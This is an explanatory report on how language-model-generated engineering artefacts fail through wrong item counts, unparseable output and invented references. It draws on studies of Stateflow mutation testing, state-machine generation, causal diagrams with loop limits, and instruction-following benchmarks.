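# Wrong counts, invalid outputs and invented references in engineering artefacts written by language models

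## What a generated engineering artefact has to satisfy

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Engineers use these models to write engineering artefacts, which are technical products that a tool or another engineer will use, such as test cases, state machines, system models, programs for computer-aided design (CAD) and ordinary source code. Requests for artefacts are usually stricter than requests for essays. The prompt, the text the engineer gives the model, often specifies an exact number of items, and the reply must follow a fixed format because a program will read it. Sometimes the model returns too few or too many items, text that the receiving tool rejects, or an artefact that refers to a state, variable or software package that does not exist. These failures are easy to confuse because the same mistake can appear as any of them, depending on which program reads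 the reply first.

### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a bit of white space. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate step, called decoding, picks one token. The program appends that token to the text, and the loop repeats with the longer text. The loop produces closing brackets and state numbers in the same way as words. It has no separate counter for items and no list in which to look up a name, so whatever the model has learned about counting or names can affect the output only through the scores.

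Decoding can work in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every score z by T before it computes the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Hydari and Iqbal calculate the effect of temperature T on four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2. The weakest candidate rises from 0.001 at T = 0.5 to 0.079 at T = 2, so if it is a wrong state number, the higher temperature makes that error much more likely. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. Even then, two runs can differ, because a provider's servers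 group requests differently each time and small numerical differences can shift the scores.

Temperature changes only how far the decoder strays from the most likely tokens, not what the model has learned (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the model rates an error as most likely, a low temperature therefore makes that error more regular instead of removing it. Early errors also tend to spread, because each new token depends on the text before it. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) points out that after an early structural mistake, the model generates the rest of the artefact from a context that is already invalid.

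The engineer can also change the prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without a worked example, while a few-shot prompt adds some. For instance, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts that contained three, six or nine examples. The examples show the wanted format instead of describing it. They are added to the text that the model continues and do not retrain the model.

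### Five checks

An engineer can put the reply through five checks, in this order:

1. Count: the reply holds as many items as the prompt asked for.
2. Parsing: a program can read the text into a data structure by the rules of its format, for example JSON, a common notation for lists and named fields.
3. References: every name or number that is supposed to point to something points to something that exists.
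4. Acceptance: the compiler accepts the artefact or, for a CAD program, the geometry kernel (the library that computes solid shapes) builds the solid.
5. Meaning: the artefact does what the engineer wanted.

An artefact can pass one check and fail the next, because each check needs information that the earlier ones do not. Counting items requires only the boundaries between them. Parsing requires the grammar of the format. Resolving references requires a list of the things that exist, since the grammar of JSON, for example, allows any number where a state number belongs. Compiling also requires the rules of the target language, such as its types and operators. None of these checks covers the engineer's intention unless somebody has written it down as a test or a formal requirement.

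*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AUTOSAR, a standard for car software. The task is to create a timing event that triggers an existing piece of software every 10 milliseconds. If the language model leaves out the event's required name, the structure is wrong. If the event points to software that does not exist, the structure may be valid but the reference fails. If the event's period is 0.02 seconds instead of 0.01, the structure and reference are both valid, but the software runs half as often as it should. Deleting the event would clear a violation, but it would also remove the behaviour the engineer asked for.

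OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide distinguishes valid JSON from JSON that also follows a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. JSON can parse correctly and still lack a field that the receiving tool needs. The guide also warns that output that follows the schema "can still contain mistakes". This limit applies to constrained decoding in general, which blocks every token that would break a grammar or schema and so can guarantee only what the grammar or schema expresses.

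Researchers divide the checks differently, so a word like "valid" tells a reader little unless the study names the check behind it. For business process diagrams, *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) first checks that a file conforms to its format's schema, because no other measure can be computed on a file that fails, and scores the rules of good modelling separately. The parser in *From Text to DSL* (2026) includes a second layer that looks for unresolved type names. *Models as Values in a Model Expression Algebra* (2026) treats name resolution as a separate condition, because a type system can enforce unique names and correct value types in advance, but whether a name resolves has to be checked at run time. In the experiment by Valle and colleagues, a transition to a missing state stopped the converter that rebuilds the state machine, whereas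 an invented variable passed through the converter and failed in the compiler. Both errors refer to something that does not exist, but the results count them separately.

Far fewer artefacts can pass a check on behaviour than a check on syntax. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models including DeepSeek-R1 8B and Qwen3 on TLA+, a language for specifying how concurrent systems behave. At best, 26.6% of attempts were syntactically valid. Only 8.6%, under one of the prompting strategies, passed the tool that checks a specification's behaviour. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a systematic review, also found several experiments in which models generally did well on syntax but struggled with semantic correctness.

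Stronger models can produce almost no invalid outputs on some tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (2026), all 570 code artefacts from GPT-5.6 compiled and only one failed validation. A Llama model in the same experiment had 47 compilation failures and another 19 failures in code that had compiled. The share of outputs lost at each check therefore depends on the model and the task, although the order of the checks is set by the artefact and the tools.

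### A worked example

The following example is invented, though its set-up resembles that of Valle and colleagues, who converted state machines to JSON and asked models for altered versions. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and a transition moves it from one state to another when a condition holds. Suppose that a door controller has five states: closed (1), opening (2), open (3), closing (4) and blocked (5). An engineer wants to find out whether a set of tests would notice a fault in the controller. The engineer gives a model the whole controller and asks for five altered versions in JSON, each with one deliberate change. The model returns this:

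```json
[
  {"version": 1, "transition": 3, "condition": "person == 0"},
  {"version": 2, "transition": 7, "target": 2},
  {"version": 3, "transition": 4, "target": 9},
  {"version": 4, "transition": 6, "condition": "timer > 5"}
]
```

The prompt asked for five versions and the reply contains four, so it fails the count check, with a count ratio (items returned divided by items requested) of 0.8. The reply parses as JSON, but version 3 has a transition to state 9, which the controller does not have. The parser accepts this because 9 is a valid JSON number. Comparing the transition with the list of states reveals the error. If the other three versions all compile and behave differently from the original, the yield (usable items divided by items requested) is 0.6.

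Two changes to the version 4 example illustrate the remaining checks. If version 4's condition were just "timer >", the JSON would still parse, because a JSON parser treats the condition as a string, but the controller's compiler would reject it. If instead the original condition were "5 < timer", version 4 would compile and run but be useless, because it would behave exactly like the original and no test could distinguish them.

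Deleting one character from the printed reply, the closing bracket at the end of version 2, would make the JSON document that holds all four versions syntactically invalid. An ordinary parser would return an error and no items, so the yield would drop from 0.6 to zero. A person reading the reply would still see four versions, but a script that counts after parsing would find none. If the results were tabulated carelessly, this formatting error would appear as a failure to count.

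This loss comes from the layout and is avoidable. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Text Sequences* (Williams, 2015) defines a format in which every item is a separate JSON text preceded by a separator character. A parser that meets a malformed text should skip to the next separator and continue. In that layout, the engineer loses only version 2 to the missing bracket and can still use versions 1 and 4. Williams also warns that items can go missing entirely, so an item's position in the sequence does not reliably identify it. Each item should therefore carry its own number, as the versions above do.

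### References that fail, and replies that are not attempts

The 9 in version 3 is an invented reference, an identifier that points to something that doesn't exist. It is also a closed reference, because the only permitted targets are the controller's five states, which are all in the prompt. Standard formats for state machines restrict references in the same way. In SCXML, published by the web standards body W3C (2015), each state has a unique identifier and a transition's target must be a legal choice among the document's states.

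An open reference points to something in an outside registry or library whose contents the prompt does not list. For example, a Python program may import a package that does not exist in the public registry. A checking program can check a closed reference against the prompt alone, but it has to consult the registry to check an open one, and the answer may change from one month to the next.

A reference can also be wrong when its target exists. Suppose the engineer asks for a new controller in which a blocked door opens again, and the model sends the transition out of state 5 to state 1 (closed) instead of state 2 (opening). State 1 exists, so the reference resolves and the controller compiles. Because no tool stops on this error and only a check of the meaning will find it, it is more troublesome in practice than an invented reference.

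*Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a language model that turns a description into a flowchart and adds an activity, E, that the description doesn't mention. If the flowchart declares E, every arrow to E resolves, and the error can be found only by comparing the flowchart with the description.

A refusal is different from all of these because the model has not attempted the artefact. OpenAI's interface returns a refusal in a separate field, and it need not follow the schema. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documentation lists separate codes for a reply that ended normally, a refusal and a reply that reached the length limit. A reply that stops at the limit may well lack its closing brackets, which makes it an invalid output, but the caller set the limit and can raise it. Researchers who pass every reply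 to the parser without reading these codes will count refusals as parse failures and overstate how often the model gets the format wrong.

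## Altered state machines: one study with all three failures

Valle and colleagues measured missing items, invented references and invalid outputs on a single task. One of the four systems in their experiment resembles the door controller in the worked example. They asked eight language models for altered state machines, 25 at a time, and recorded how many came back, how many the researchers' software could turn back into a state machine, and how many compiled.

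### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. An engineer introduces a small fault into a copy of a program, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If at least one test gives a different output on the mutant than on the original, the tests have detected the mutant. Otherwise the mutant is "alive", and the tests may have a gap. The mutation score is the number of detected mutants divided by the total, so tests that detect 18 of 20 mutants score 0.9.

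Equivalent and duplicate mutants waste effort. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, as the rewritten timer condition did in the worked example, so it lowers the score without revealing a weakness in the tests. A duplicate behaves like another mutant, so testing it takes time and adds no information. Running these mutants is especially slow for control software, because each test simulates the system over time. One test of the pacemaker in this experiment includes signals that last 300 seconds.

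The four systems are Stateflow models. Stateflow is a notation for state machines inside Simulink, a MathWorks tool for modelling control systems. States have actions, transitions have conditions, and junctions split or merge the paths between states. The fridge controller, for example, has a state CLOSE_NORM for when the door is closed and the interior is cold enough. When DOOR_SENSOR equals 1, a transition leads to the state OPEN, which switches on the light. A mutant could make that transition fire when DOOR_SENSOR does not equal 1, or set ALARM to 1 instead of 0 in CLOSE_NORM.

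### From diagram to prompt and back

A parser first writes the states, transitions and junctions of the diagram as JSON. A second program builds the prompt from this JSON, adding the number of mutants wanted, the output format, a few rules (names and positions must stay the same) and sometimes examples. The language model returns the mutants as JSON. A converter then tries to build a Simulink model from each one, and Simulink tries to compile the result.

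The prompt has two forms. The Global form includes the whole machine, and the language model may change any part of it. In the Local form, a program first selects one state, transition or junction, and the prompt includes only that element. For a transition, the Local prompt also lists the identifiers of the states and junctions that the transition may connect.

The door controller has 5 states and 10 transitions, the fridge 4 and 8, the elevator 5 and 12, and the pacemaker 11 and 17. Valle and colleagues ran every combination of the two forms, four settings for examples (none, three, six or nine) and six temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Each language model therefore received 48 requests, or 1,200 mutants, per system, for a total of 38,400 mutants. The language models date from March 2023 to September 2024, so the results are for models that were two to almost four years old by December 2026.

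For comparison, a rule-based program made 200 mutants of each system. It has 8 operators for changing states and 11 for changing transitions. Half of its mutants contain exactly one change, and the other half may contain several.

### What came back

The averages over the four systems show where each language model lost mutants. The "buildable" column gives the share of returned mutants that the converter could turn into a Simulink model.

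| Mutants from | Released | Count ratio | Buildable | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | April 2024 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 (16B) | July 2024 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Hermes 3 (8B) | August 2024 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
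| Mistral Small (22B) | September 2024 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Rule-based program | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On individual systems, the count ratio ranged from 0.870, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the pacemaker, to 1.000. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a ratio of 1.000 on all four systems. These are averages, so an extra mutant in one reply could offset a missing one in another, and Valle and colleagues do not give the exact-count rate. They requested 38,400 mutants, and the count ratios imply that they received about 37,000.

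Miscounting may explain little of the shortfall. Each language model received 96 Global requests, and five of the eight models returned too few mutants. Each of those five ratios matches a whole number of complete replies out of 96, to within the last printed digit: 89 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.927), 87 for Gemma 2 (0.906), 93 for DeepSeek-Coder-v2 (0.968), and 94 for both Hermes 3 and Mistral Small (0.979). This pattern would be unlikely if the models had stopped at 22 or 24 mutants. More probably, most replies held 25 mutants and a few held nothing usable, as happens when one misplaced bracket makes a JSON document invalid. On the Local requests, a few replies probably did contain too few mutants, because the ratios for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.995) and Gemma 2 (0.997) are too close to 1 for even one whole reply to be missing.

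The buildable share ranged from 0.827 (Hermes 3 on the door) to 1.000 (GPT-4o on the pacemaker). Compile rates were lower, from 0.550 (Hermes 3 on the door) to 0.895 (GPT-4o on the elevator). The rule-based program returned every mutant, and the converter could build all of them. Between 0.920 and 0.985 compiled, depending on the system. In their discussion, Valle and colleagues say that the language models' buildable share and compile rate were both "typically in the 0.90-0.97 range". That is about right for the buildable share, but no language model reached a compile rate of 0.90 on any system.

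The rule-based program can't invent a state because it never writes identifiers itself. It reads the list of states and transitions from the state machine, picks a state or transition at random and applies an operator that fits. To redirect a transition, it picks the new target from the existing states. A language model writes the identifier itself and can get it wrong. Even so, up to 8% of the rule-based mutants failed to compile.

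### How many of 25 are left

Gemma 2 on the pacemaker had a count ratio of 0.895, a buildable share of 0.838 and a compile rate of 0.598. How many usable mutants this leaves depends on what the compile rate is a share of. Valle and colleagues define it as the proportion of mutants that compile "after generation", which could refer to all returned mutants or only to the buildable ones. The two readings give different yields:

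- Share of returned mutants: 0.895 × 0.598 = 0.535, or 13.4 of the 25 requested.
- Share of buildable mutants: 0.895 × 0.838 × 0.598 = 0.449, or 11.2 of 25.

The published tables support the higher figure. One groups the mutants by system and the other groups the same mutants by prompt form, so a language model's overall compile rate should be the same in both. For DeepSeek-Coder-v2, both tables give 0.615 if the rate is a share of returned mutants, but they give 0.617 and 0.622 if it is a share of buildable mutants. With returned mutants as the denominator, the tables agree to within rounding for all eight language models. With buildable mutants, they differ by 0.002 to 0.005 for six of the eight.

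On that reading, when Gemma 2 is asked for 25 pacemaker mutants, it fails to produce 2.6 of them, another 3.6 fail in the converter and 5.4 fail in the compiler, which leaves 13.4. Some of these are useless for testing because they are duplicate or equivalent mutants. Gemma 2's duplicate rate on this system was 0.131 and its equivalent rate was 0.046. If those rates are shares of the compiled mutants and do not overlap, about 11 usable mutants are left.

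Over the whole experiment, about 26,800 of the 38,400 requested mutants compiled, a yield of 0.70. The rule-based program's yield, measured at the same point, was 0.95.

### Four kinds of error

Valle and colleagues examined a sample of the failed mutants and found four main causes. The door controller from the worked example, with its five states, can illustrate each:

1. Invalid reference: the mutant changes state 12, which does not exist.
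2. Wrong end of a transition: the mutant sends a transition to a missing state, as version 3 did with state 9, or leaves out the target altogether.
3. Invented variable: a condition tests "obstacle == 1", but the controller has no variable named "obstacle".
4. Malformed logic: a condition breaks off after its operator, as "timer >" did.

Malformed conditions, invented variables and the few transitions that had lost their source or target all got past the converter and failed in the compiler. References to elements that do not exist were the most common problem during conversion, but the analysis gives no count for any of the four types.

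The converter rejected about 2,600 (7%) of the roughly 37,000 mutants that arrived, so invented states and transitions affected at most about 7% of them. The compiler rejected another 7,600. This larger group includes the mutants with invented variables, but nobody has separated those from the ones with malformed conditions. An engineer who wants to reduce failures on this task should probably start with the variables and the syntax of conditions.

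### Temperature, examples and context

Temperature made little difference compared with the prompt, although Valle and colleagues call its effect strong. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the average count ratio from 0.975 to 0.952, the buildable share from 0.935 to 0.916 and the compile rate from 0.736 to 0.700.

Without examples, the buildable share was 0.932 when the language model saw the whole machine and 0.818 when it saw only one element (the Local prompt). The compile rate fell further, from 0.804 to 0.572. Valle and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole machine helps a language model respect its structure and variables. This is plausible because the Local prompt for a state contains only that state. Three examples raised the Local figures to 0.925 and 0.672. These examples were mutants from the rule-based program, so they may have helped by showing the format, real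 names, or both. Six or nine examples gave almost no further improvement.

Part of the Global form's advantage comes from mutants that are equivalent to the original machine. Without examples, 37.6% of the Global mutants were equivalent, against 12.1% of the Local ones. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 60.5% of its Global mutants, partly because it sometimes returned the machine unchanged, and an unchanged copy of a working model compiles. If the equivalent rate is a share of the compiled mutants, removing the equivalents leaves about 0.50 of the returned mutants under both forms without examples. With three examples, the Global form still leads, 0.72 to 0.64.

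Without examples, the average duplicate rate fell from 0.450 under the Global form to 0.218 under the Local form, although Valle and colleagues write in their conclusion that the Local form increased the rates of duplicates and equivalents. Four of the eight language models, including GPT-4o, produced somewhat more duplicates under the Local form. The other four produced fewer, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate fell from 0.682 to 0.249.

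### Are the surviving mutants worth having?

Valle and colleagues argue that language models are worth using despite the losses, because they are faster, produce fewer duplicates and equivalents, and introduce faults that are harder to detect.

The headline figure of 13 times faster comes from the best case, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 0.51 seconds per door mutant and the rule-based program needed 6.66 seconds. On the elevator and the fridge, Llama 3 was slower than the rule-based program. The rule-based program is also slow for its kind. ITEA's *MUT4SLX mutation testing for Simulink models* describes a rule-based tool that inserted 70 mutants into a helicopter control system in less than a second. The whole analysis then took 8.14 hours, or about seven minutes per mutant. If other Simulink systems are similar, avoiding a useless mutant saves far more time than generating one six seconds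 faster.

The language models had a lower duplicate rate than the rule-based program in 29 of the 32 combinations of language model and system. On the pacemaker, the rate was 0.041 for GPT-4o mini and 0.340 for the rule-based program. However, the rule-based program draws its changes at random and doesn't discard repeats. In a machine with five states and ten transitions, 200 random changes are bound to include repeats, and a simple filter could remove the exact copies before anyone runs a test.

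The claim about equivalent mutants does not hold in general. The language models produced fewer of them than the rule-based program in only 12 of the 32 combinations. GPT-4o produced fewer on every system, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder-v2 and Hermes 3 produced more on every system. On the elevator, the rate of equivalent mutants was 0.477 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.035 for the rule-based program.

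Valle and colleagues measured difficulty with a score that is high when few tests detect a mutant and those tests detect few others. The language models' mutants scored higher in 19 of 32 combinations, and those from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 did so on all four systems. The case for GPT-4o is fairly strong because, although it lost 18% of its mutants before testing, the rest were more varied and harder to detect. The case for the weaker models mostly fails. Engineers would also not necessarily make the faults that are hard to detect, and the experiment did not compare the mutants with real faults.

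### The same trade in Java

A much larger study of Java code, *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did make that comparison. It generated more than 700,000 mutants and compared them with 851 real bugs. DeepSeek-V3, with the study's prompt, reached a real-bug detection rate of 91.1%, compared with 66.9% for Major and 40.1% for PIT, two rule-based tools. This is the best evidence that mutants from language models can be worth the effort, although it comes from ordinary code and not from state machines.

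The losses were similar too. In Java, 76.4% of GPT-4o's mutants compiled, compared with 97.6% of Major's. The two most common types of compile error among the GPT models' mutants were calls to unknown methods and damage to the code's structure. A call to a method that does not exist is the Java counterpart of the invented variable in Stateflow, and the compiler catches the error in both languages.

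### State machines from text

Other researchers have asked language models to write a new state machine from a description. They request one machine at a time, so they measure what is missing from each machine instead of a count ratio.

Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026), in *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, generated random machines, described each transition in an English sentence and asked GPT-4o to reconstruct the machine as a table. Every state had to respond to five inputs, so a ten-state machine had 50 transitions. Each experiment used 30 machines. GPT-4o got 1, 2 and 5 machines wrong in the three experiments with five-state machines, and 7 and 9 wrong in the two with ten-state machines. A different prompt raised these numbers to 15 and 26 respectively, so the failure rate depended heavily on the prompt. Missing transitions were the most frequent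 fault in the ten-state machines, averaging 0.43 per machine.

Nguena Timo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to repair the faulty machines. When the prompt named the wrong and missing transitions, GPT-4o corrected all 11 faulty machines in at most three attempts. It corrected none of the seven faulty ten-state machines when the prompt gave only a sequence of inputs and the outputs the machine should have produced, which show that a machine is wrong but not where.

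Realistic descriptions are harder because they leave some details unstated. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026) used the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the output is right) and recall (how much of the required content the output includes). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 for states and 0.75 for transitions. GPT-4o scored 0.23 for guards (the conditions on transitions) and 0.00 for actions.

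Claude Sonnet 4.5 often left out required parts of state machines but almost never invented any. In *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment*, Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine problems from a university course, with 508 required elements in total. A single prompt, used on seven of the problems, gave a precision of 0.911 and a recall of 0.674. Human raters found no element that contradicted the description, and precision fell below 1 only because some elements were partly right. A second prompt, used on all nine problems, asked the model to check its draft against a list of common mistakes and gave a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.846. Even then, the model missed about 30% of the actions and 20% of the guards. One mistake on the list was giving a history state a name such as "H_Mode", which made parsing fail because the parser accepts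 only "H".

Newer models have had similar trouble turning a design into code. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 state machines from embedded software projects. The models drew state machines from descriptions reasonably well but were clearly weaker at writing the code for them. The study scored that code by its similarity to the original, so the result does not show how much of it would compile.

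### Newer models on Stateflow and Simulink

The Stateflow group has since returned to the fridge, door, elevator and pacemaker systems with a different task. In *Hype Meets Reality*, Irshad, Valle and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to repair 19 faulty versions of these systems. They designed the prompts to make most of the earlier failures very unlikely. In each prompt, they asked for one change to the text of one state or transition, listed the available variables and forbade inventing others. The rule-based part of the program redirected transitions, so the language model never had to name a state.

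Each language model still produced a valid repair for only 4 of the 19 faulty systems, while the fully rule-based program repaired 16. Some of the missed repairs were tiny. In one elevator model, the fix was to replace a multiplication sign with a plus sign, and none of the three language models found it. GPT-5.5 did repair one pacemaker fault that the rule-based program never solved. Both methods had one hour per run, and the language models were not given the reasons earlier attempts had failed. Irshad and colleagues do not report compile rates, so some attempts may not have compiled, and others may have compiled but changed the wrong thing.

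Agents, which are language models that can use tools, can test their own work before they hand it over. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents access to Simulink and 101 descriptions of engineering systems to build as Simulink block diagrams, a different kind of model from a state machine. Claude Opus 4.8 delivered a file in 94.7% of runs and a model that compiled and ran in 86.5%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.7% and 94.7%. Each of these two agents produced a model with the required parts and connections in only about three quarters of its runs.

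Language models also invent references when they write code that builds block diagrams. *SimuGen* (2025) lists block paths that do not exist in the library and wrong port numbers among the common errors in code for building Simulink models. An agent may find such errors if it can run the Simulink model it builds. Zhang and colleagues took ten tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 always delivered a model that ran, and switched off simulation while leaving compilation available. The share of runs that delivered a file fell to 53%, and the share that produced a working model fell to 33%. The high success rates for agents therefore reflect checking and repair, and readers can infer little from them about how often a first attempt would have worked.

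## Requested counts in causal diagrams and in general instruction tests

The mutants in the last section were separate list entries, so a program could count them after parsing the list. Engineers also ask for specific counts of things that are not separate entries, such as eight feedback loops in a diagram, which depend on how the parts connect, or 500 words in a summary, which set its length. A model may handle one of these requests well and another badly.

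### Causal diagrams with a minimum or a maximum

A causal diagram represents the quantities in a system as variables, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first influences the second. A feedback loop is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point without passing through any other variable twice. In a diagram of road rage, for example, congestion might raise drivers' stress, stress might cause accidents, and accidents might make the congestion worse. Modellers in system dynamics, a field that simulates how such systems change over time, often begin with a causal diagram.

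In March 2025, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, asked 11 language models for causal diagrams on two topics, the American Revolution and road rage. Each topic came with nine different instructions, which makes 18 tests. One instruction named three variables that the diagram had to include. The other eight set limits:

- at least 10 variables, or at most 5
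- at least 8 loops, or at most 4
- at least 6 loops, with either at least 8 variables or at most 15
- at most 4 loops, with either at most 5 variables or at least 5

The models returned their arrows as JSON through an interface feature that guarantees parseable output, so broken JSON could not be mistaken for a wrong count, as it probably was in the state-machine experiment.

On average, the models passed 66.7% of the tests. GPT-4.5-preview did best with 83.3%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did worst with 44.4%. Every model passed the two tests that only named variables, so the average for the 16 tests with a number in them was 62.5%.

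Of the 66 failures, 40 occurred only because the diagram had too few loops. Two more diagrams had too few loops and too few variables. Each type of limit appeared in six of the 18 tests, so it was tested 66 times across the 11 models.

| Limit in the prompt | Times set | Times missed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of loops (6 or 8) | 66 | 42 |
| Maximum number of loops (4) | 66 | 8 |
| Minimum number of variables (5, 8 or 10) | 66 | 8 |
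| Maximum number of variables (5 or 15) | 66 | 11 |

The models missed 64% of the minimum loop counts and between 12% and 17% of the other limits. Of the 42 diagrams with too few loops, ten were one loop short and six had none. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, missed all six of its minimum loop counts and passed every other test.

The topic made a large difference. The models missed the minimum number of loops in 30 of 33 attempts on the American Revolution and in 12 of 33 on road rage. None of the 11 models produced eight loops for the Revolution (o1 came closest, with six), while seven did so for road rage. The models may have treated the historical topic as a story. Several of the Revolution diagrams used the Boston Massacre or the Boston Tea Party as variables, and a one-time event has causes and effects but is hard to fit into a loop. Schoenberg and colleagues had already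 noticed a tendency towards long causal chains without feedback while building the tool, and had strengthened the prompt to counter it.

These scores are too coarse to rank the models. With 18 tests per model, each test accounts for 5.6 percentage points, and GPT-4.5-preview beat GPT-4o by one test. Fifteen passes out of 18 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 61% to 94%. The difference between loops and variables is better supported because it pools all the models, but it still comes from only two topics.

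The limits were also one-sided. A diagram with 30 loops passes a test that requires at least eight, so the experiment did not measure how often requests returned exactly the requested number. A request for exactly eight loops would presumably have failed more often.

In a separate set of 24 tests, some of the same models correctly wrote loops that somebody else had designed. Schoenberg and colleagues invented nouns such as "frimbulators" and "whatajigs", described every link between them in a sentence, and asked the models to turn the description into a diagram. The hardest descriptions contained five overlapping loops. GPT-4.5-preview and o1 got every arrow right in all 24 tests, including whether each influence was positive or negative. But o1 missed four of its six minimums for loops in the other tests, so its difficulty was apparently in designing a diagram with enough loops.

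Weaker models sometimes altered the names, producing invented references of the closed kind. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "woziewhats" for "whoziewhats", and Llama 3.3 once replaced all the nouns with their initials.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The same group has launched BEAMS, an initiative at the University at Buffalo, to extend the tests, including to models complete enough to simulate.

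### Why a loop is harder to count than a variable

The reply lists variables by name, so adding one name raises the number of variables by one, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like. It lists arrows but not loops, and the number of loops depends on all the arrows together.

Suppose congestion, stress and accidents all influence one another. The diagram then has three variables and six arrows, two between each pair. Each of the three pairs forms a loop (congestion to stress and back, for instance), and two more loops pass through all three variables, one in each direction. The diagram therefore has five loops.

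Now add a fourth variable, such as police patrols, and link it in both directions to the other three. The diagram has 12 arrows. There are 6 loops through two variables, 8 through three and 6 through all four, so the total is 6 + 8 + 6 = 20. For n variables with arrows in both directions between every pair, the number of loops is

L(n) = Σₖ C(n, k) × (k − 1)!, for k from 2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n variables and (k − 1)! is the number of different closed routes through those k. Five variables give 84 loops. Going from three variables to five adds two names to the reply and 79 loops to the diagram.

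Few real diagrams link every variable to every other, but the same difficulty arises in sparser ones because one arrow can belong to several loops. In the four-variable diagram, every arrow belongs to five of the 20 loops, so deleting any arrow leaves 15. Deleting an arrow from a plain chain of ten variables does not change the count, because a chain has no loops. A language model writes the arrows one after another, and the effect of the next arrow on the count depends on every arrow before it. The model can therefore exceed a maximum as easily as it can fall short of a minimum. Both o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite returned nine loops for road rage when the limit was four.

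These requests can be met. A simple way to build a diagram with exactly eight loops is to link one central variable in both directions to eight others, which takes nine variables and 16 arrows. Each outer variable forms one loop with the central one, and there are no others because the outer variables are not linked to one another. The hard part is finding eight two-way influences that are true of the topic, because the model has to satisfy the count and the subject matter at once.

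Schoenberg and colleagues suggest that users who get overly simple diagrams should name more variables in the prompt and let the model add the links. This makes sense because the models always included the variables they were told to include. However, it does not guarantee loops, because extra variables can also lengthen a chain.

### Items in a list

Requests for a number of list items are much closer to the engineer's usual request for test cases or mutants. The best recent evidence comes from *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026), which tested seven models on 600 prompts with 35 types of requirement. In many prompts, the requirements apply to one part of the reply rather than the whole. In one example, the reply must be a news brief in the form of a JSON object with two fields. The headline must contain two given words and be at most 60 characters long, and the other field must hold a list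 of three items with at most 15 words each. A checking program finds each part of the reply and tests it separately.

The 35 types include the length of a list, the number of bullet points, the number of headings and the number of fields in a JSON object. None of these is among the five hardest types for the models. The fifth-hardest had a pass rate of 81.4% over all seven models, so each of these counts must have had a pass rate at least that high.

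Three of the five hardest types concern the length of a text:

| Requirement | All seven models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 53.5% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 28.5% |
| Number of words | 67.3% | 96.7% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| Number of sentences | 81.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 62.0% |

Mao and Chen describe these as exact counts, but their definitions say that the character requirement sets a range and that the word and sentence requirements can set a minimum, a maximum or an exact number. The pass rates therefore cover a mixture of limits, and would probably be lower for exact counts alone.

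The pass rates for individual types also appear to leave out any part of a reply that the checker could not find, although an engineer would count a missing list as a failure. Gemini 3 Flash met only 24.1% of all its requirements but passed between 78% and 86% of the checks in each of the five hardest types. Both can be true only if a missing section counts against the total but not against the individual types.

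Another of the five hardest types required a value from a given set, which is very similar to a closed reference. The pass rate was 75.6% across all models and 82.4% for GPT-5.5. The number of cases seems to have been small, since 14 passes out of 17 would give 82.4%.

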